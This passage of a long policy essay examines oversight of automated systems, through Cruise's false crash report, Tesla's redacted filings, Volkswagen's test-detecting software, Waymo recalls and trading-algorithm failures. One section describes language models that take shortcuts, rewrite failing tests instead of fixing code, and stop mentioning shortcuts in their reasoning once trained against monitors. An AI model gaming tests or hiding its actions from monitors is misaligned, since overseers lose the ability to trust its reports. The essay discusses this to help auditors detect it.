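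That afternoon Cruise sent NHTSA a written report. The agency required a description of "post-crash details", but Cruise left out the dragging, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video the same day but did not correct the omission in its next report, ten days after the crash. California's motor vehicle department said it learned of the dragging only from another government agency. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October.

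NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million in September 2024 for incomplete reports, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report*. In November, Cruise admitted giving the agency a false record to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. It agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, set up a compliance programme and report on it every year. Prosecutors can revive the charge if Cruise breaks the three-year agreement. The fines were small for a subsidiary of General Motors, and losing the permit almost certainly did Cruise more harm.

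A longer decision log would not have prevented any of this. If the car had kept the log that European rules require, the entries would probably have shown a detected collision, a controlled stop and the car safely at rest. A correct response would have produced the same entries. The video showed what had happened, but people had to watch it to the end to see it. Regulators therefore need both the raw recording and the company's account of it, and enough staff to compare the two.

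### Tesla's redacted reports

NHTSA publishes the crash reports that companies file under its Standing General Order, but companies can ask it to keep parts confidential. Tesla has blacked out the crash description in 99.9 per cent of its reports on level 2 (driver assistance) systems, according to *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, a running investigation by Electrek, a news site that is often critical of Tesla. Tesla also withholds the software version and whether the car was within its operating conditions. General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none of their descriptions. Tesla files about 85 per cent of all level 2 reports, but Electrek thinks Tesla's customers also drive the most miles with such systems, so its share of reports alone is not evidence of danger.

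NHTSA can read the parts of crash reports that Tesla blacks out, but researchers, journalists and victims' families can't. By mid-October 2026, Electrek had matched nine fatal crashes to local news stories by comparing the time, town and vehicle. In one, in Lake Mary, Florida, a lorry ran into a Tesla that had stopped in a live motorway lane, and the Tesla's driver died. State troopers couldn't explain why the car was there. Tesla reported that the car's speed was zero and that driver assistance was engaged. This doesn't prove that the software stopped the car, but anyone investigating the death would want to know whether it did.

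*Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) adds that the Dutch authorities' file on the system is also closed to the public, so secrecy is not limited to self-certification. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further matches.

The Washington Post sued NHTSA for the missing data. Tesla argued that competitors could use the data to "assess the efficacy" of its hardware and software, The Drive reported. In March 2026 a federal judge let the agency keep Tesla's crash descriptions and software versions secret, according to FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026). The judge did not accept the agency's reasons for withholding other makers' data, and left open whether the agency could withhold Tesla's data on operating conditions.

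The ruling depended partly on NHTSA's routine approval of Tesla's requests for secrecy, which the judge found Tesla had reasonably come to rely on. If NHTSA announced that it would publish future descriptions, Tesla would probably have a weaker case for keeping them secret.

Tesla had been the only operator of an automated driving system (ADS) to redact every crash description, but in May 2026 it released the descriptions of all 17 of its robotaxi crashes, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes*. In six of them, another road user ran into a stationary Tesla. In two, a remote employee took over a stuck car and drove it into a metal fence at 8 mph and a construction barricade at 9 mph, respectively. By July there was a third such crash, into a tree stump, according to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*. Publication mostly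 helped Tesla, but it also revealed a risk in remote driving that the crash count alone did not show.

A late or missing report is worse than a redacted one, because it keeps information from the regulator as well as the public. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla reports that had arrived months after the crashes, although they were due within one or five days. According to NHTSA (2025), Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection and said it had fixed it. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) lists more than 100 reports that might have been late. The agency also asked about crashes that customers had described in complaints or warranty claims but that Tesla might never have reported.

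To find a crash that a company hasn't reported, someone has to look at sources the company doesn't control, such as police files, insurance claims and local news. Electrek noticed one death in New Jersey that way. The death was missing from the federal data at first but appeared in the next release.

### Volkswagen and the emissions test

A company can also give a regulator accurate measurements of a machine that behaves differently during the test than in normal use. From 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States that met the limit for nitrogen oxides in the laboratory but exceeded it on the road. According to Resources, a magazine on environmental policy, Volkswagen did this because some of the engines couldn't meet the American limit without losing performance.

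In a laboratory emissions test, a car's driven wheels turn on rollers while it follows a published schedule of speeds. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation (2015), Volkswagen's software monitored the steering wheel's position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. If these matched the test, the software ran the emission controls fully. Otherwise it reduced them, and the car emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount.

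Engineers at West Virginia University, not regulators, found the discrepancy. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, paid them to drive three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment on board. In *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder, Besch and colleagues reported that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times. Both had passed laboratory tests. Volkswagen offered technical explanations and a recall, but California's regulators retested the recalled cars and still found high emissions. The company admitted the truth in September 2015, after officials refused to approve its 2016 models without an explanation.

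The legal scholar Cary Coglianese uses the Volkswagen case to argue that performance standards have a built-in weakness, because a firm that may choose how to meet a standard can also choose a way to evade it. *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (Coglianese, 2017) distinguishes evasion from "teaching to the test", where a firm satisfies the letter of the rule but defeats its purpose. The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* describes a similar case from the 1990s involving makers of lorry engines. Their engines passed a laboratory test that averaged emissions over more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque, but on the road the onboard computers allegedly adjusted the fuel mix for responsiveness. *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Nash) reports that the manufacturers settled for $83 million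 in 1998. That was a record at the time, but it did not deter Volkswagen, whose own bill came to $14.7 billion.

Vague standards have a different weakness, which is that officials can misjudge whether something meets them. New Zealand's building code stated what a building should achieve and left the method to builders. Officials had to judge whether new materials would keep the rain out, and they often judged wrongly. Many of the resulting homes leaked and rotted, without anyone needing to cheat a test. A safety case for a car is closer to New Zealand's code, whereas a braking formula is closer to the emissions limit. *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, 2017) asks regulators to compare performance standards with the alternatives and consider how they will enforce each one, but it does not call for abandoning performance standards.

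A driverless car could detect a test more easily than a diesel engine could, because it has cameras and a map, and a test track with foam pedestrians looks different from a city. Software could also adapt to a test without anyone intending to cheat. If a maker trains it repeatedly on the situations in a published test, it may learn features of the test itself, such as the shape of the dummy. Measuring cars in ordinary traffic, without telling the maker which cars or when, guards against both deliberate cheating and accidental adaptation to the test.

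### Who pays the auditor

European carmakers pay the technical services that test their vehicles for approval, and firms in most industries hire their own external auditors. An auditor who fails a client may lose that client's next contract, and a reputation for leniency may attract other clients.

The best evidence on how audits are affected when companies pay their own auditors comes from Gujarat, India, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues tested a different system on a random group of factories. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accuracy. Under the old system, many auditors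 had reported readings just below the legal limit when the true ones were above it. Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from ending the factories' payments to their auditors.

After the Volkswagen scandal, the European Union let manufacturers keep paying for approval but added later checks. Regulation (EU) 2018/858 requires national authorities to check at least one vehicle for every 40,000 newly registered, and allows the European Commission to fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 for each vehicle that doesn't comply. These rules reduce the conflict of interest less than the Gujarat scheme did, but they make it more likely that someone will expose a lenient approval.

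The Cruise investigation shows that a company-paid inquiry can criticize the company but may stop short of the most damaging conclusion. In January 2024 the law firm Quinn Emanuel blamed "poor leadership" and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but concluded that the evidence so far did not establish that Cruise had meant to mislead anyone. Ten months later Cruise admitted to prosecutors that it had submitted a false record with intent to influence a federal investigation. Quinn Emanuel may have had less evidence than the prosecutors, and an admission made to settle a charge isn't the same as a finding after a trial. Still, the public inquiry reached the conclusion that was worse for the company. Prosecutors also gave Cruise credit for publishing Quinn Emanuel's report.

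An auditor's access matters as much as who pays for the audit. Cruise gave Quinn Emanuel unlimited access, and the firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people. It did not interview the regulators, who could have said what they saw on their screens, and it couldn't determine which video Cruise had shown the motor vehicle department. Cruise's incident database recorded which employees had opened it but not which photographs they had viewed, so the firm couldn't tell who had seen the pictures of the scene. The firm's brief did not cover the safety of the cars. An auditor of a fleet would want to choose which journeys to examine, because a company that picks the sample can leave out the bad ones without falsifying anything.

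### A log that exposes tampering

An auditor with full access still has to know that nobody has altered the log. A hash chain can help with this. A hash function turns any data into a short code of fixed length, like a fingerprint, and a small change in the data gives a completely different code. In a chain, the computer calculates each fingerprint from the new entry and the previous fingerprint:

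$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i)$$

Here *e* is an entry, *h* is its fingerprint and *H* is the hash function. Haber and Stornetta proposed linking records this way in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991).

Suppose a car records its speed every second as it brakes before a collision, and its maker later changes the third speed from 25 km/h to 15 km/h. A toy rule can illustrate how this change affects the chain of fingerprints. Each new fingerprint is the remainder after multiplying the previous one by 7, adding the speed, and dividing by 97. The chain starts from 1.

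| Second | True speed | Fingerprint | Altered speed | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 47 | 40 | 47 |
| 2 | 38 | 76 | 38 | 76 |
| 3 | 25 | 72 | 15 | 62 |
| 4 | 0 | 19 | 0 | 46 |

The last fingerprint is now 46 instead of 19, although the last speed is the same. With this toy rule, the maker could change the fingerprint back to 19 by changing the last speed to 70. With a real hash function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find a substitute value that restores the original fingerprint.

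The maker could still recalculate the whole chain after the change, and the new log would look consistent. The car can prevent this by sending its latest fingerprint to someone else, such as the regulator, at regular intervals. If it does so every hour, the maker can rewrite at most the last hour without detection. The regulator learns nothing useful about the journey from the fingerprint, so the method has little effect on privacy.

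A hash chain protects only what was recorded, even if the record is wrong or incomplete. If Cruise's taxi had kept one, it would have preserved the incorrect label "side collision". Volkswagen's laboratory results could also have been stored in one, since they were genuine, though they did not reflect the cars' emissions on the road. An event that was never recorded has no hash, so the chain cannot reveal that it is missing. Requiring an entry every second, even when nothing happens, would make gaps visible, but an entry made on time could still omit a cyclist.

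### Why a neural network acted

Even a complete and accurate log may not explain a decision. After the crash in Tempe, investigators could follow how Uber's software kept reclassifying the pedestrian, because the software labelled objects before deciding how to respond. An end-to-end network need not produce any labels that a person would recognise. Its log might contain only the input images, the braking command and the millions of numbers computed in between.

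Suppose such a car fails to brake in time for a cyclist at dusk. The network may not have distinguished the bicycle from the background. It may have learned that cyclists at that kind of junction usually stop, or reacted to a reflection that no person would notice. The stored images and the late braking are consistent with all three explanations, and each calls for a different repair. Rerunning the network on the images would reproduce the mistake but wouldn't show which explanation is correct.

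Engineers can learn more by changing the images and running the network again. If it brakes when they brighten the scene but not when they move the cyclist closer, poor light is the likelier cause. These tests require the exact software version and the original sensor data, so a regulator has to make sure the maker keeps both. They also give the regulator a rough idea of how often the mistake would happen again, which is more useful to it than the reason for the mistake. A court deciding whether the maker was careless might still want the reason.

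### Written reasoning as evidence

This problem can also arise with language models, even though many of them write out their reasoning before they answer or act. An auditor can read that text much as one would read an employee's notes, but it is another output of the network and may leave out factors that influenced what the model did.

Training can make a model's written reasoning a less reliable record of what it did. Suppose a developer wants a model to stop taking shortcuts, meaning ways of appearing to finish a task without doing it properly, and penalises it whenever its written reasoning mentions one. The model can avoid the penalty by giving up shortcuts or by leaving them out of its reasoning. Suppose it takes 100 shortcuts both before and after the training, but mentions 90 of them before and 60 after. The number of unmentioned shortcuts has risen from 10 to 40, but an auditor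 who counts mentions will conclude that shortcuts have fallen by a third.

The same thing could happen without an explicit penalty. If a developer keeps retraining a model until monitors stop flagging its reasoning as suspicious, the model may stop writing down what the monitors look for. Written reasoning is therefore better evidence when nobody has trained the model to make it look good, and an auditor should ask the developer about such training before relying on the reasoning.

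When a model mentions a shortcut in its written reasoning, that is a valuable lead for an auditor, but a model can also take a shortcut without mentioning it. The auditor therefore also needs a separate log of what the model did, such as which files it opened and changed. If someone asks a model to repair a program and it rewrites the failing test instead, the file log will show the change whether or not the model mentions it.

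## Can faults be corrected before they spread?

A driver who misunderstands the law on school buses is a danger only on the roads that one person uses. If a robotaxi fleet's software contains the same mistake, every car can repeat it until someone notices, finds the cause and installs a correction. The expected number of failures in that time is

$$N = f \times m \times t$$

The number of failures before a fault is corrected is the failure rate per mile, multiplied by the miles the fleet drives each week and the number of weeks the correction takes. If a fault appears once in a million miles, a fleet that drives four million miles a week, as Waymo's did in early 2026, will produce 32 failures in eight weeks. A fleet five times as large would produce 160. Two faults in Waymo's cars illustrate how long a correction can take, and similar failures followed both repairs.

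### School buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing red lights or has extended its stop arm, a folding stop sign on its side, because children may be crossing. Waymo's software had long included a feature to keep its cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. On 20 August 2025 the company released a version with a new way of predicting other road users' movements, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Cars that had stopped for a school bus then sometimes calculated that they were blocking it and drove on, according to Waymo's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The older feature had not caused this before the prediction method changed, so testing either part alone would probably have missed the fault.

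The first known case occurred on 22 September. Waymo told NHTSA that its own monitoring had identified the event, but the company recognised it as the first sign of a fault only later. In October, engineers investigated why cars were passing school buses more often and found the cause. Outsiders had noticed by then. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, citing media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Government Technology writes that the coverage concerned a car in Atlanta on 22 September, so it was probably the same event. School districts in Austin and Atlanta also reported violations to the police, who issued citations, according to Education Week (2026). Waymo's monitoring may have recorded the failure first, but its account does not establish that the company understood the problem before the public did.

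Waymo decided on 30 October to send out a correction ahead of its normal schedule, and installed it on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. Austin's schools had documented 19 violations, and complained that five of them came after a 5 November letter in which Waymo said updates were in place. Some of the cars in those five cases may still have been running the old software, since the installation wasn't finished until 17 November.

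On 24 November an NHTSA official asked Waymo whether it would stop driving while children travelled to and from school, as the district had requested, and whether it planned a recall (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The district repeated its request on 4 December after another violation, and Waymo refused because it disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk (Community Impact, 2025). Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers at handling school buses. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December.

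One later violation had a different cause. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and sent a remote assistance agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. This account, from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), is preliminary. The car sent the right question and the agent answered it wrongly, so correcting the August fault could not have prevented the violation. Eight days later, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reported a total of 24 violations in Austin.

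In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents it had counted took place after Waymo finished installing the correction, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The incident rate could still have fallen a good deal, because the faulty version had been in wide use for only about two months, while the period afterwards was much longer and the fleet was growing. Outsiders can't check this because the agency withheld the total from its public filing. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post on the filing.

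### Construction zones

On 11 April 2026 a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a freeway construction zone. Five more did so on 19 April. The company's safety committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving until it had given the cars better information about closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed off a lane. Waymo told NHTSA in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards.

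The company doesn't explain in that filing how it learned of these events, but at least one passenger noticed the problem in May. Elliot Slade, who was in one of the cars, told reporters, "The Waymo started freaking out as we got closer to the merge" (The Washington Times, 2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, and SFist (2026) reported that the suspension covered the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami.

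Waymo decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles, began updating them on 16 June and finished on 29 June. The update was meant to help the cars recognize construction zones better and slow down if they might be in one. Freeway rides began to return on 25 June.

The entries into closed lanes resumed in the autumn. Waymo reported eight between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none with a collision or injury (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). California's motor vehicle department cited three cars that entered a closure on Route 101, though its spokesperson dated that to 5 November (Associated Press, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Another car tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. The department barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. Its spokesperson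 told KQED that it did so because these incidents followed the restrictions and corrections of the spring. Waymo then filed a new recall for all 4,488 of its vehicles. It had no software remedy, so the interim correction was to keep the cars off freeways.

| | School buses | Construction zones |
|---|---|---|
| First known event to first restriction on driving | No restriction | 9 days |
| First known event to start of the software update | 44 days | 66 days |
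| Time to update the whole fleet | 12 days | 13 days |
| Completed update to next known failure | 17 days at most | About 3 months |
| Completed update to official action over new failures | Nearly a year | About 4½ months |

### One update for every car

Supporters of driverless cars reply that a single update corrects the whole fleet, whereas nobody can retrain human drivers that way. The two cases partly support this argument. Waymo installed each update on more than 3,000 cars in less than two weeks. Five human drivers passed the same Austin school bus on 12 January, and correcting their behaviour would have meant finding and persuading each of them.

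However, installing the update accounted for only a small part of the delay. Most of the time was spent recognising a pattern, finding the cause, and writing and testing a correction. Sharing software between cars does not speed up these steps, although a larger fleet produces the evidence sooner.

An update also corrects only the faults that engineers have understood. Ramp signs in Phoenix, cones in the Bay Area and a police car weaving across a freeway all mean that a lane is closed, but they look quite different on camera. The June update may have worked in the situations engineers had studied but not in others. A person who has learned to stay out of one closed lane will usually recognise the next, even if the cones are a different colour.

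An update can spread a fault through a fleet as quickly as a correction. The August 2025 update introduced the school-bus failure to thousands of cars that had not shown it before. A company can limit this danger by sending each update to part of the fleet first. A trial on 5 per cent of the fleet for two weeks would cover 400,000 miles and have only a 33 per cent chance of revealing the hypothetical fault that appears once in a million miles. A trial on a quarter of the fleet for three weeks would cover three million miles and have a 95 per cent chance. But if the update is a safety correction, the rest of the fleet would keep the old fault for those three weeks.

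The defenders are therefore right about distributing corrections but say little about diagnosing faults. Their argument would be much stronger if companies published how often a failure occurred before and after each correction.

### Harm without a crash

None of Waymo's reported failures at school buses or construction zones caused a collision, so they don't worsen the crash rates that compare so well with those of human drivers. But the absence of collisions is weak evidence that the failures were harmless. By the rule of three, 24 illegal passes without a collision show only that the risk is below about one in eight per pass, and nobody would accept a risk near that for schoolchildren. A better measure would be the number of violations per thousand stopped school buses that the cars meet. The bus cameras can record some of the violations, but only the company knows how many stopped buses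 its cars met.

Harm from delayed ambulances is even harder to count. If a heart attack patient dies after a stationary car holds up the ambulance for three minutes, the hospital records the heart attack as the cause of death, and nobody may ever establish whether the patient would have lived without the delay.

In a letter of 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) told developers of driverless cars to fix what it called "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other emergency workers. Some cars had blocked ambulances and firefighters. The agency noted that human drivers who get in the way face fines and even jail. Waymo was the main target, according to Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026). Morrison, NHTSA's head, told Claims Journal that emergency crews are "not bringing extra people to drive the vehicle off".

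The letter announced meetings with developers by the end of July and threatened enforcement against those who did not deal with serious safety concerns. On 31 July the agency asked for comments on new voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on emergency responders. The comment period runs until 31 July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs. NACTO, an association of city transport departments, replied in *A national AV framework must address the needs of cities* (2026) that responders have been unable to move the cars quickly from emergency scenes.

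Waymo made a more concrete correction in November, when it recalled its whole fleet because the cars might not stay stopped when a police officer signalled by hand. Rivers notes that the company had solved this problem before it filed the recall. The fix addresses one way the cars can obstruct the police, but not the problem of a car stopping in front of a fire station.

### San Francisco without power

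A fleet can also cause trouble when each car drives cautiously. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but it sometimes sends a remote assistance agent a request for confirmation before the car proceeds. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the requests surged, the agents fell behind, and cars waiting in the road added to the congestion. The company suspended its service and resumed it the next day.

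One car that pauses for a minute at a dark traffic signal is a small nuisance, and an examiner who tested it alone might well have approved of its caution. The harm came from many cars needing the same few people at once. A safety case for a single vehicle could easily miss this, so an authority has to ask what happens when hundreds of cars meet the same problem at the same time. Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross more decisively. That deals with dark signals, but a mobile network failure could still leave cars without help.

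In October 2026, British officials suggested that the UN working group consider requirements for how an automated driving system (ADS) performs when expected remote support does not arrive, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### Who can act, and how fast

A company can act fastest because it controls the service. Waymo limited freeway driving a day after the May incidents, without waiting for an order. But it kept its freeway service running through eight more incidents in October and early November, and it refused to pause around school hours in Austin. How quickly it acted depended on how serious it judged the pattern to be, and it earns money from the service it would have to stop.

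An American software recall usually takes longer than the correction itself. Waymo had finished its school-bus updates 15 days before its safety board decided on the recall. NHTSA can order a recall if a maker refuses to conduct one, but it has to investigate first. A recall is still useful after the repair because it forces the company to give a dated public account of the fault and gives the agency a stated remedy to check, as NHTSA is now doing for school buses.

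During a recall, a company can also rely on operating limits while engineers work on the software. Waymo's cars might slow down for flooded lanes on faster roads without stopping (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026)). As an interim remedy, the company tightened its weather limits and updated its maps by 20 April 2026. SFist reported that about a month later Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas. Such operating limits work only if the company can tell in time that a road is about to flood.

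A regulator can act faster through a permit. California's motor vehicle department added the freeway restriction to Waymo's deployment permit two days after the last reported entries. Austin's school district had plenty of evidence but no permit to change, so it could only ask. A permit could also state in advance that, for example, three entries into closed lanes within a month would automatically suspend freeway driving. Nobody would then need to debate whether a pattern existed while the cars stayed on the freeway.

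The UN rules require makers to build in remote termination, so an authority that orders a shutdown knows the maker can carry it out on every car. But the rules don't yet require a record of each remote termination. A British list of corrections to the texts, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, includes this omission. Without a record, an investigator may find that a car stopped in a tunnel and have to ask the maker why.

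### Stopping a whole fleet

Shutting down robotaxis remotely could block traffic, as stopped cars did in San Francisco. Halting trading on a stock exchange creates no such obstruction. Suppose an authority shuts down 500 robotaxis in one city, and 5 per cent of them stop where they block a lane. If ten crews need half an hour to move each car, clearing all 25 will take an hour and a half, and the crews will have to get through the traffic that the cars are holding up.

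Stopping also reduces safety if people drive instead. On Waymo's own figures, replacing a week of its driving with average human driving would lead to about 12 more injury crashes. A complete shutdown over a fault that affects only school buses could therefore do more harm than good. A pause during school journeys would have avoided most of the danger in Austin, with much smaller drawbacks. Waymo should have accepted that pause until it had evidence from the road that the correction worked.

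The right way to stop self-driving cars depends on the fault. If cars misread construction zones, they can finish their current trips on ordinary streets and stay off freeways. If an update has damaged the braking, or an intruder has taken control of the software, letting each car finish its trip may be worse than stopping it immediately and blocking some lanes.

Recovery from a fleet-level failure has to be planned before the failure happens. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed that the UN rules require an emergency recovery plan for such failures. It also proposed explicitly linking monitoring results to corrective action and a review of the vehicle's approval (GlobalAutoRegs). The proposal is a candidate for the next round of amendments, which the working group is planning for 2026 to 2028, so these requirements don't yet apply to makers.

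A useful plan for stopping a fleet would name who may order the stop, where cars should pull over and which crews would move any that can't. It would also set the order in which cars return to service, since restarting all of them with an untested correction would expose the whole fleet to any new fault in it. An authority could rehearse the plan by stopping 20 empty cars on a quiet night and timing how long the streets take to clear.

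## Automated trading since 2010

Financial regulators had to work out how to stop fast software long before robotaxis blocked streets. Computers place most orders in modern stock markets without a person approving each one. Trading records are unusually good because every trade has a price, a time and two parties. But records could not prevent a crash in 2010 or a ruinous software error in 2012, and regulators now also require automatic limits, tests, off switches and trading halts.

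### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of leading American shares fell about 600 points in five minutes and regained most of that in the next twenty. At its lowest it was about 9 per cent below the previous day's close.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, investigated with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, or contracts to trade at a set price on a later date. Their staff traced the fall largely to one firm's sale of 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The firm's software was set to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-speed traders bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the software sell faster. If they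 traded 10,000 contracts among themselves one extra time, the software would try to sell another 900 in the next minute, although no new buyer had appeared.

The futures exchange's computers then paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Its price soon began to recover, but many individual shares were still falling. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a few minutes earlier, some at a cent a share. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

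The agencies took nearly five months to explain the crash. They published preliminary findings on 18 May and final ones on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Investigators had needed the underlying order books, which include offers that never led to a trade, according to an SEC speech that October. Gensler (2023), a later SEC chair, recalled that the SEC had no consolidated set of these records and had to ask the exchanges for them. Mary Schapiro, who led the SEC at the time, told The Fiscal Times that being unable to reconstruct trading easily "is not acceptable to me".

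### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In 2012, Knight Capital, a firm that handled about a tenth of American share trading, lost more than $460 million in one morning. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes in detail how this happened.

Knight had a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. To take part in a new scheme at the New York Stock Exchange, Knight wrote code to replace a feature called Power Peg, which it had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that used to turn on Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers but missed the eighth, where the setting still activated Power Peg.

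Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg. When Power Peg later ran again, it could not detect when an order was complete, so it did not stop trading.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| From 27 July 2012 | Knight installs the new code in stages and misses one server. Nobody checks the installation. |
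| 1 August, 8:01 | An internal system begins e-mailing staff about an error, "Power Peg disabled". It sends 97 such messages before the market opens, and nobody acts on them. |
| 9:30 | The market opens, and the eighth server starts sending orders without stopping. Senior staff see a large position building up. |
| 9:30 to about 10:15 | Technicians look for the cause while the system keeps trading. They remove the new code from the seven working servers, which then start running Power Peg too. |
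| About 10:15 | Knight stops the orders. |

While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight made more than four million trades in 154 stocks. This left it holding about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing another $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. It lost roughly $10 million a minute. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight accounted for over half the trading, so some other investors got better prices than they otherwise would have and others got worse ones.

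People at Knight were watching throughout, but their monitoring screen raised no alarms, did not display the limits that staff were supposed to enforce, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight also had no procedure for when technicians should disconnect a faulty system. They tried to repair it while it was running, and their main attempt made the problem worse.

### Hard limits before an order is sent

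The SEC already had a rule meant to prevent this. It adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010, and most of it had applied to Knight since July 2011. The rule requires brokers to have automatic checks that block an order before it reaches the market if:

- it would take the customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital limit
- its price or size is outside set bounds
- it appears to duplicate another order

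Brokers must also keep a written description of their controls and review them at least once a year. The chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply.

Knight needed an enforced limit on its total position. A limit on the size of each order would have done little, because Knight's trades averaged only about 100 shares. The unwanted positions built up in an internal account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block an order. The positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so a connected limit would have stopped the trading almost at once.

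Knight's reviews missed this because compliance staff mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each one worked, without asking what would happen if the program that sent the orders went wrong. The chief executive certified only that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule. Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk accidentally used test data in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm corrected that mistake without considering whether other systems could send erroneous orders, much as Waymo's first correction for construction zones did not prevent later failures.

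Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first case under the market access rule, according to the SEC (2013). It also had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls, and the SEC's staff could object to its choice. The penalty was less than 3 per cent of the $460 million trading loss, so it added little to the incentive firms already had to avoid such losses. The rule is useful mainly because it makes firms install controls that they might otherwise neglect until after a disaster.

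A limit also has to be low enough to stop erroneous orders. In 2016 Merrill Lynch paid $12.5 million to settle SEC charges that its controls had failed to do so. For one stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day, it had set a limit of five million shares per order, or about 63 days' worth of trading. Brokers have a reason to set high limits, because a blocked order annoys a customer immediately and a disastrous order may never come.

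### Europe's tests and kill switches

The European Union's Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which has applied since January 2018, covers more stages of a trading program's development and use. Firms must test an algorithm away from the live market before using it, then introduce it with preset limits on such things as the number and value of its orders. Each year they must check that their systems can handle twice the highest number of messages from the previous six months.

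Once the algorithm is running, the firm must check its orders against hard limits and monitor it in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a problem. It must also have a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of its outstanding orders. At its average pace, Knight would have made about 7,400 trades and built up $12 million of unwanted positions in five seconds, so an alert followed quickly by a kill switch would have limited the damage but not prevented it.

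Firms also have to assess their own compliance every year. Risk staff write a report, internal auditors examine it and senior managers approve it. This is more demanding than a single signature, but everyone involved works for the firm. In August 2025, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reviewed algorithmic trading firms under rules Britain had retained from its time in the EU, and found weaknesses in some firms' self-assessments and documentation.

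### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell a collection of shares worth $58 million. He typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the one for value, and created an order worth $444 billion.

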